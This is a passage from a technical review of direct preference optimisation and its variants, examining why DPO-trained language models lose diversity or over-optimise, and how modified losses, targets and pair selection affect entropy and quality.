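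The timing supports the same conclusion. During the first epoch every pair is new, so the model can't yet lower its loss by memorising individual labels. A decline that begins a quarter of the way through must have another cause. One possibility is that training on the pairs also changes responses outside them. Park and colleagues observed such an effect in the rewards implied by the DPO model, β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). These rewards had little or no correlation with length on the stored responses, but length explained 30–46% of their variance on the model's own answers. Preferred responses in the data were only slightly longer (averaging 80 tokens against 76 in the dialogues), but the model extrapolated far beyond that difference.

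Memorisation probably matters more in later epochs, when the model trains on the same labels again. Either cause could explain the steady decline over four epochs in the χPO experiments.

### Why the KL penalty weakens

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, attribute the drift to the way DPO enforces its KL penalty. Near the start of training, when the margin is close to zero, the loss for a pair is approximately

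log 2 − (β/2) · margin + (β²/8) · margin².

The middle term raises the margin, and the last term, which is squared, restrains it. If the pairs come from the current model, the average gradient of the squared margin is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference model, so the squared term acts as a KL penalty. With stored pairs, this holds only while the model stays close to the reference model. Further away, the squared term still restrains the responses that the reference model wrote, but nothing restrains other responses.

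Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between four responses. At large β, the gradient of the offline restraint points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence. As β falls, the two gradients soon diverge and can even point in opposing directions. The approximation also overstates the restraint for a pair with a single label, because the approximation has a minimum at a margin of 2/β, whereas the true loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

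*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports a related explanation from the developers of TR-DPO, a DPO variant that periodically updates the reference model. As the margin grows, the curvature of the loss approaches zero, so the loss constrains the model less. At β = 0.1 and a margin of 46, the curvature is about 4% of its initial value. Updating the reference model returns the margin to zero and restores the curvature, but it also moves the target. In Lee and colleagues' dialogue experiments, TR-DPO moved the model further from its starting point than ordinary DPO did.

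The remedy that Nguyen and colleagues propose, IS-DPO, uses importance sampling to imitate training on fresh samples. It multiplies each pair's loss by

(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) · (π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)),

with a limit on extreme values. Pairs that the current model would be likely to produce get more weight. If training has made the preferred response 10 times less likely and the rejected one 100 times less likely, the pair's weight falls to 1/1,000.

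A comparison of IS-DPO with DPO and earlier remedies used Llama-3.2-3B, again on the summarisation task. A separate reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results, and training lasted two epochs. At β = 0.01, DPO and most earlier remedies peaked after 30–40% of the data, then got worse as KL divergence increased. IS-DPO continued to improve or stayed level, at a much lower KL divergence. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved further from the reference model than the other methods and achieved a higher win rate.

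IS-DPO stopped moving away from the reference model at a KL divergence of about 30 nats, which Nguyen and colleagues compare to early stopping. As the stored responses become less likely under the current model, their weights shrink until the updates almost vanish. The results at the two values of β support this reading. IS-DPO moved less than the other methods when β was small and more when β was large, so its final distance from the reference model depended less on β than theirs did. If it had converged to the KL-regularized optimum, that distance would have depended strongly on β.

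Overtraining was still an open problem in 2026, when Barla and colleagues noted that continued DPO training can leave a model worse than it was at the start.

### Entropy rises, then falls

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tracked both the variety and the quality of answers in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained the 7B and 35B versions of Cohere's chat model Command R for one epoch with DPO, IPO or a hinge loss similar to SLiC's. They tried six settings of each method, recorded results every 50 steps, and used a reward model to compare the answers with those of other chat models.

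They measured variety in two ways. Top-10 entropy is the entropy over the ten most likely next tokens, which they used as a low-compute substitute for sampling many answers to one prompt. They also counted distinct n-grams, the different sequences of one to five tokens that appear across answers to different prompts, and corrected for length.

Under DPO and IPO, top-10 entropy rose at first and then fell, with the turning point often coinciding with the peak in quality. Distinct n-grams kept rising after entropy began to fall. Shi and colleagues suggest that the overtrained models were still producing varied text, but more of it was irrelevant or nonsensical.

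Simple squeezing does not predict the early rise in entropy, since it should make the most likely token more dominant from the start. A narrow target doesn't predict the rise either, but it is compatible with it, because entropy can rise on the way to a narrow target if the responses that gain probability were initially less likely.

Shi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the falling probability of preferred responses. The tokens in these responses were initially among the most likely, so when they lost probability, the other leading tokens caught up and entropy rose. Once the others had overtaken them, entropy fell. Suppose a preferred token and an alternative start with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, then reach 0.5 each, and finish at 0.2 and 0.8. Entropy rises from 0.50 to 0.69 and returns to 0.50. The final distribution is as varied as the first but favours a different token. A fall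 in entropy late in training therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has become less diverse than its reference model.

The reversal was temporary in some of the 7B runs on a second dataset, where entropy later began to rise again and quality improved with it. A single measurement of diversity could therefore depend heavily on when training stopped, which makes comparisons between DPO and PPO at arbitrary checkpoints less reliable.

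### Can overtraining make a model more random?

In the hinge-loss runs on UltraFeedback, by contrast, the 7B model's top-10 entropy continued to rise while its ten most likely tokens lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary. The model's output became more random and its quality declined. Shi and colleagues warn that such a flat distribution can make a model switch languages mid-answer.

Top-10 entropy alone can miss this kind of change. Suppose ten tokens share 99% of the probability equally and 10,000 others share the remaining 1%. If the ten tokens' share falls to 60%, the effective number of tokens rises from about 11 to about 310. But the entropy among the top ten, with their probabilities rescaled to add to one, does not change.

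The hinge-loss result shows that overtraining on stored preference pairs can flatten a distribution instead of collapsing it. It is not direct evidence about DPO, because the main part of the hinge loss does not use the reference model and so does not have the target that DPO shares with PPO. The top ten tokens also kept their share of probability in the runs on the second dataset, at both model sizes. For DPO, the evidence against a steady collapse is the early rise in entropy and the continuing rise in distinct n-grams.

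DPO can also end in something closer to collapse. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on an artificial task in which it chose one of three actions three times in a row, giving 27 possible sequences. The network first learned to imitate three sequences and then trained on a single preference between two of them. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, much of the probability moved to sequences outside the training data and tended to concentrate on a few of them. Repeated DPO runs distributed the probability differently, as one would expect if the loss has many equally good solutions. The trend was similar at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, so a stronger penalty did not prevent it. A task with only one preference pair exaggerates the problem, but it shows that drift can produce a narrow distribution that the preference data does not support.

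### Token entropy and whole responses

Top-10 entropy measures variety in the choice of the next token, so it can be a poor guide to variety across whole responses. Suppose a model's answers are 200 tokens long and differ only in one token, a name chosen from 1,000 equally likely options. Its average entropy per token is only 0.035, although its answers can name 1,000 different people. A second model always makes the same points in 200 tokens but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at each of 20 positions. Its average entropy is twice as high, at 0.069, but the roughly one million responses it can produce are all wordings of the same answer.

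*PrAg-PO* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on mathematics, makes the same distinction between local uncertainty and the diversity of complete sequences. In its experiments, token entropy often spiked sharply when training collapsed, so high entropy can be a symptom of failure, as in the hinge-loss runs.

The two kinds of variety often change together. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tracked both while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO. The rank correlation between token entropy and the variety of word sequences was 0.89, and both fell further with more updates on each batch of samples. That result makes top-10 entropy a reasonable warning sign, but it comes from on-policy training on checked answers. Overtrained DPO may behave differently, especially if much of its new variety is nonsense.

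The measurements on Command R are also limited because distinct n-grams across prompts can increase while answers to each prompt become more alike. A model that has collapsed to one fixed answer per prompt will still score well on this measure if each answer uses unusual words. Falling top-10 entropy and rising distinct n-grams are therefore compatible with a loss of diversity among answers to the same prompt, which is the kind of diversity that matters for collapse. Sampling many answers to the same prompts at each checkpoint would show whether this loss occurred.

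### Comparison with PPO

PPO has a similar problem, which researchers call reward over-optimization. Scores from the reward model keep rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or declines. The usual explanation is that on-policy sampling produces new kinds of response, the reward model overrates some of them, and PPO then makes those more common.

Rafailov and colleagues found that a formula from earlier work on PPO also fits their results for offline methods. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b as constants fitted to the data, quality follows

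d · (a − b · log d).

The formula rises until d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. Its average error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence that PPO and DPO deteriorate for the same reason.

The fact that DPO declines at all is more informative than the exact shape of the decline. DPO doesn't sample during training but deteriorates in much the same way as methods that do, so on-policy sampling can't be the sole cause of over-optimization. This is only indirect evidence about diversity, because quality can decline without any loss of variety. Still, it means that deterioration far from the reference model isn't by itself a sign of PPO's feedback loop.

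Rafailov and colleagues also suggest how an offline method could have a similar problem. At the token level, DPO implicitly gives each partial response a value that depends on a sum over every possible next token, including tokens that never occur at that point in the data. When β is small, the largest term dominates the sum, so a single overrated token can raise the value of the partial responses that lead to it. DPO could therefore exploit its own errors about unseen text without sampling that text.

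Training on fresh samples may even limit the loss of quality. Nguyen and colleagues point to Tang and colleagues' experiments, in which quality fell at high KL divergence under both online and offline training, but more under offline. If sampling were the main cause of over-optimization, quality should have fallen more in the online runs. Online training could still reduce variety more, as it did when Lanchantin and colleagues had models invent people.

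## Does diversity return when the target is changed, or when the optimizer is?

Researchers can use modified versions of DPO to test what causes diversity loss. Some versions change the target, either directly or through the preference data, while others keep the target and change how the model is trained toward it. Diversity has risen in experiments with both kinds. The largest gains came from changing the target or the data, but many of these changes reduced quality somewhat, and several of the trained models did not match what their new targets predict.

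### Weighting entropy separately

The KL penalty equals the trained model's cross-entropy with the reference model (the average of −log π_ref(y) over the trained model's responses) minus its entropy. In Soft Preference Learning (SPL), Slocum and colleagues give each its own weight and maximise

average of r(y) + α · entropy − β · cross-entropy.

Setting α = β gives the usual objective. The new optimum takes three steps to derive.

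1. All three terms are averages over the model's own responses, so the objective is the average of r(y) − α · log π(y) + β · log π_ref(y).
2. This equals −α · KL(π‖π_SPL) plus a constant, where π_SPL(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α). The objective is therefore highest when π = π_SPL.
3. The ordinary target is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Raising it to the power β/α gives π_SPL.

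With T = α/β, the SPL optimum is the ordinary target at a temperature of T, applied to whole responses instead of single tokens. The substitution that produces DPO also works here and gives the loss

−log σ(α · log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − β · log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l))).

Raising β weakens only the influence of the reward, while SPL also weakens that of the reference model. In the earlier 60/40 example, the two have the same effect: doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the target's odds from 58:1 to 7.6:1, and so does SPL with T = 2. But if raters are indifferent and the reference model favours A by 9:1, the odds stay at 9:1 for every β, while SPL with T = 2 reduces them to 3:1.

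Sampling temperature differs too, because it rescales each token's distribution separately. Suppose a model gives response X 30% of the time (0.6 for its first token and 0.5 for its second) and response Y 28% of the time (0.4 and 0.7). After X's first token, 50 rare tokens split the other half of the probability equally, while after Y's first token there is only one alternative. At a sampling temperature of 2, the rare tokens gain so much probability that X falls to 7%, while Y falls only to 27%. A temperature applied to whole responses keeps X slightly ahead of Y.

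Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's preference dataset at β = 0.1, with T between 1 and 11, and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of diversity, including embedding distance, against three measures of quality. SPL had a better trade-off than DPO with a raised sampling temperature in all nine combinations, and a better trade-off than DPO with more selective sampling rules in six of them.

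On mathematics, ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems. But on the hardest school problems, with 128 attempts each, SPL at T = 1.2 outperformed DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised sampling temperature by 4%. SPL at this setting needed 84 attempts to match what DPO achieved with 128.

The chat results support the idea that DPO's loss function controls diversity, but the trained models were probably far from the SPL optimum. Suppose that at every position the ordinary target gives one sensible token 90% of the probability and spreads the rest evenly over 50,000 others. At T = 11, the sensible token's share would fall below 0.01%, and the optimum would be almost pure noise. But Slocum and colleagues found that SPL never produced mostly nonsense, even at T = 11, probably because the stored pairs contain fluent text and training on them does little to make nonsense more likely. SPL's advantage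 over sampling temperature may therefore depend on the model not reaching the optimum.

### The same lever in the other direction

In *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025) proposed an equivalent loss, H-DPO, mainly to make models less diverse. Their entropy coefficient is the T above. They trained a Mistral-7B SFT model on UltraFeedback and measured diversity at a sampling temperature of 1.

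| T | Entropy | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.72 | – | – |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | – | – |
| 1 (DPO) | 1.32 | 26.4% | 28.8% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 28.8% | 29.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 28.7% | 27.8% |

Entropy rose and fell with T, as the formula predicts. At T = 1.2 it was 30% higher than under DPO, but accuracy was reported only for T = 1 and below, so the gain can't be compared with any change in accuracy. On HumanEval, the model with T = 1.1 solved more problems than the DPO model only when the number of attempts exceeded 100.

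Omura and colleagues also found that a smaller T, combined with a higher sampling temperature, gave more entropy at the same accuracy on MMLU-Pro. This seems to conflict with the finding by Slocum and colleagues that a larger T was better than a higher sampling temperature. The tasks may explain the difference, since variety is of little use on a multiple-choice question with one correct answer.

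### Replacing the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues attribute DPO's loss of diversity to the "mode-seeking" nature of the reverse KL divergence. But the KL penalty alone is lowest when the trained model equals the reference model, so by itself it would not narrow the model's outputs. The narrowing comes from combining the penalty with a reward, which makes the target distribution depend exponentially on the reward.

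*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) introduces f-DPO, which replaces the penalty with another member of a family called f-divergences. Each member has a convex function f, and the loss for a pair is

−log σ(β · f′(u_w) − β · f′(u_l)), where u = π(y)/π_ref(y).

For reverse KL, f′(u) is log u plus a constant, which gives DPO. For forward KL, f′(u) is −1/u, and each response's probability at the optimum is its reference probability times β/(c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. This factor usually grows much more slowly with reward than an exponential.

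*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae et al., 2025) compared several of these penalties on Pythia 2.8B. All runs started from the same SFT model and used Anthropic's dialogues, with the same β and learning rate. GPT-4 judged the answers against the preferred responses in the dataset. The first column below gives what the odds would be at each optimum in the 60/40 example with β = 0.1.

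| | Odds of A to B at the optimum | Win rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 1:1 | 33.5% | 3.51 |
| Forward KL | 8:1 | 34.5% | 3.35 |
| α-divergence (0.1) | 37:1 | 47.5% | 3.13 |
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 58:1 | 48.5% | 2.80 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 170:1 | 52.0% | 2.72 |
| χ² with KL | 11:1 | 53.5% | 2.37 |

In the first five rows, sharper optima go with lower entropy, which is good evidence that the target influences diversity under offline training. The last row, which uses the χ² penalty behind χPO, breaks this pattern. Its optimum should be broader than DPO's if Kim and colleagues used the same mixture of χ² and KL as χPO, yet it had the lowest entropy. That entropy figure may exaggerate how narrow the model was, because its answers shared slightly less wording than DPO's. Its self-BLEU score, which measures overlap between answers, was 0.134, against 0.145 for DPO.

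Forward KL recovered 78% of the entropy that DPO had removed but lost nearly all of DPO's gain in win rate. Answering 78% of prompts with the SFT model and the rest with the DPO model would give the same average entropy. The win rate would be about 37%, slightly better than forward KL's, so by this standard forward KL preserved diversity mainly by learning less.

The α-divergence did better, recovering 46% of the lost entropy with a win rate of 47.5%, compared with about 42% for a mixture with the same entropy. Against the SFT model's answers, its lead over such a mixture shrinks to about two points. All the win rates are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 comparisons each. The standard error would then be about 3.5 points, so even the larger lead is uncertain.

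### Changing which response wins

Another approach keeps the DPO loss and changes the pairs. In Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), Lanchantin and colleagues choose a pair for each prompt as follows:

1. Sample a pool of responses and score them with a reward model.
2. Set aside the responses with scores near the top of the range and those with scores near the bottom. A threshold determines how wide these two groups are.
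3. Use the most unusual response in the top group as the preferred one, and the most typical response in the bottom group as the rejected one.

A response counts as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are rare in the pool, or if another language model rates it as different.

These labels reward rarity as well as quality, so DivPO is partly a change of target. Suppose the labels act like an extra reward of −k · log π_ref(y). The target is then proportional to

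π_ref(y)^(1 − k/β) · exp(r(y)/β).

If k = β/2, the reference model's 9:1 preference between two equally good responses shrinks to 3:1. If k = β, the preference disappears, as it does among good responses under MARA. If k is greater than β, the rarer response becomes the more common one. DivPO does not set k directly. If the rarer response wins every comparison, the labels correspond to an unlimited bonus, and the bonus's actual size depends on when training stops.

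The effect was large when Lanchantin and colleagues had models invent people. Diversity is again the share of distinct names, cities and occupations among valid outputs. DivPO used word frequency in this experiment.

| | Diversity | Valid outputs | Score from a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| Offline DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% | 0.139 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% | 0.139 |
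| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

Sampling from the current model was associated with lower diversity under DPO but higher diversity under DivPO, so on-policy training doesn't always reduce diversity. When the labels favour rare responses, fresh samples show which responses have become common, and training can make those less likely.

The gains were smaller on stories when quality was equal. When models listed five words for a story, DivPO with a 30% threshold produced 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, with a 6.4% lower quality score. Lanchantin and colleagues then gave the lists to the original Llama model, which wrote a paragraph from each. With a 1% threshold, the paragraphs from DivPO's lists matched those from DPO's in quality (0.1638) and had almost the same number of distinct words (709, against 708 for DPO). A 10% threshold raised the count to 737 and lowered quality to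 0.1625. Paragraphs from the original model's own lists had 766 distinct words and a quality of 0.1609.

### Targets for several successful strategies

*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that do tasks in several steps, such as shopping on a website. Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) starts from a successful attempt and returns to a point in the middle, where a larger model proposes other actions and carries each one through to success or failure.

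DDO uses the ordinary DPO loss for pairs of one successful and one failed action. For two successful actions, it sets target odds equal to the reference model's odds raised to a power between 0 and 1. With the default power of 0.5, odds of 9:1 become 3:1. The best margin for such a pair is therefore finite, unlike under ordinary DPO with a single label.

Ko and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on three benchmarks: BabyAI (navigation), BabaIsAI (puzzles with changeable rules) and WebShop (online shopping). Every method learned from the same collection of actions. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks, at a sampling temperature of 0.6 except in the last row.

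| | Success rate | Distinct successful strategies per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 |
| DPO with DivPO's pair selection | 67–69% | 0.32–0.33 |
| DDO | 76% | 0.40 |
| DPO, sampling temperature 1.5 | 67% | 0.39 |

DDO increased both success and variety. But the measure of variety counts distinct strategies per attempt, so it also rises when a model succeeds more often. Dividing it by the success rate gives roughly 0.55 distinct strategies per success for the reference model, 0.46 for DPO and 0.53 for DDO. On this rough measure, DDO recovered most of the variety DPO had lost but did not exceed the reference model's variety.

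The last row shows that raising the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 increased DPO's variety by a quarter and lowered its success rate by only one point, although Ko and colleagues argue that a higher temperature recovers variety at the expense of success. The DPO model could still produce many of the missing strategies but did so less often at the lower temperature.

Ko and colleagues also varied the power on BabyAI. A power of 1 preserves the reference model's odds between successful actions, so the target doesn't narrow the choice among them. But the number of distinct strategies per attempt still fell from 0.49 in the reference model to 0.42, about the same as under DPO (0.43), while success rose from 82% to 90%. A power of 0, which makes all successful actions equally likely, gave 0.48, less than the 0.52 at the default setting. Something besides the target odds between successful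 actions must have affected variety, perhaps because training on a few actions changed the probabilities of others.

### The same target with a different loss

Kim and colleagues offer a more direct test of the optimizer. Their Bregman preference optimization (BPO) has the same optimum as DPO but weights pairs differently during training. It treats preference learning as estimating a ratio, R = e^(−β · margin). At the optimum, R equals the odds that raters choose the response labelled as rejected. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and B is labelled as rejected, R is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. DPO fits R with the loss log(1 + R). Kim and colleagues prove that a family of other losses has the same optimum, provided the model can represent it.

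The version that performed best, called SBA, has the loss

R^(λ+1)/(4(λ + 1)) − R^(−λ)/(4λ),

where λ is adjustable. For a pair that the model already ranks confidently, the push on the margin shrinks under DPO but can grow under SBA. It starts at 0.50 under both, leaving out a factor of β. When β · margin reaches 2, it is 0.12 under DPO and 0.69 under SBA with λ = 0.5.

With the same dialogues and SFT model as before, SBA raised the win rate from DPO's 48.5% to 57.0% and entropy from 2.80 to 3.01, recovering 30% of the entropy that DPO had removed. Self-BLEU fell from 0.145 to 0.132, so the answers shared less wording. On Reddit summaries, at a sampling temperature of 0.25, the win rate rose from 47% to 61% and entropy from 0.276 to 0.318. In both tests, diversity increased without reducing quality.

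If both losses had reached a single shared optimum, the models would have had the same entropy. They didn't, so either at least one loss fell short of its optimum or the data allowed several optima. The rise in entropy is also surprising, because when each pair has one label, SBA with a positive λ has no finite minimum and pushes the margin up harder as it grows. Kim and colleagues report that larger values of λ spread the margins more widely and that entropy also rose, up to a point. Large margins on the training pairs therefore don't always mean less varied answers.

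A related method, f-PO, also starts from DPO's target but changes how training measures the model's distance from it. Its forward KL version is DPO, and its reverse KL version had an entropy of only 2.32 and a win rate of 49.5%. The low entropy is what one would expect if reverse KL makes imperfect models narrower, which could matter for PPO. But Kim and colleagues used a simplified version of f-PO that doesn't guarantee the same optimum, so the target may have changed too.

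### Reducing the squeezing effect

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's preference loss and change the point at which training calculates its gradient. Each step works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the DPO loss for the model's output layer.
2. Move that layer's weights a small distance in the direction that increases the loss.
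3. Calculate the gradient for the whole model from there, and apply it to the original weights.

This favours solutions where small changes in the weights don't raise the loss much. Luo and colleagues show mathematically that pushing down a rejected response makes errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most, and that their correction slows this growth. In a small artificial example, the correction reduced squeezing and reversing its sign made it worse, which is stronger evidence for the mechanism than an improvement alone would be.

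In GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B, the method made preferred responses more likely and stopped the model's most confident response from gaining probability. On Pythia 2.8B, the win rate against the preferred responses in the dialogue dataset rose from 56.4% to 60.5%. These experiments measured likelihood and quality but not the variety of new samples, so, like the work on gradient gating, they show that training can limit squeezing but not how much diversity this restores.

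### From remedy to cause

A remedy can restore diversity without addressing what reduced it. In the earlier on-policy example, the target kept the odds between two correct answers at 3:1, but the feedback loop raised them to 10:1. Applying a temperature of 2.1 to the trained model's whole responses would bring the odds back to about 3:1, although the target had caused none of the extra narrowing. Similarly, SPL could compensate for squeezing, and a better optimizer could hide the effects of a narrow target by stopping short of it.

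Changing the target and the loss separately in one set of experiments is more informative. Kim and colleagues came close to this by combining three penalties with two losses. The table gives entropy, with the win rate in brackets.

| Penalty | DPO's logistic loss | SBA |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 3.35 (34.5%) | 3.24 (39.5%) |
| Reverse KL | 2.80 (48.5%) | 3.01 (57.0%) |
| Jensen–Shannon | 2.72 (52.0%) | 2.86 (55.0%) |

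Going from Jensen–Shannon to forward KL raised entropy by 0.63 under the logistic loss and by 0.38 under SBA. Changing the loss had a smaller effect, between −0.12 and +0.21, and its direction depended on the penalty. The target therefore affected entropy more than the loss did in this experiment. But much of that effect came from the forward KL models, which also improved least over the SFT model. The reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon models were closer in quality, and among them changing the penalty changed entropy by 0.08 to 0.15, while changing the loss changed it by 0.13 to 0.21.
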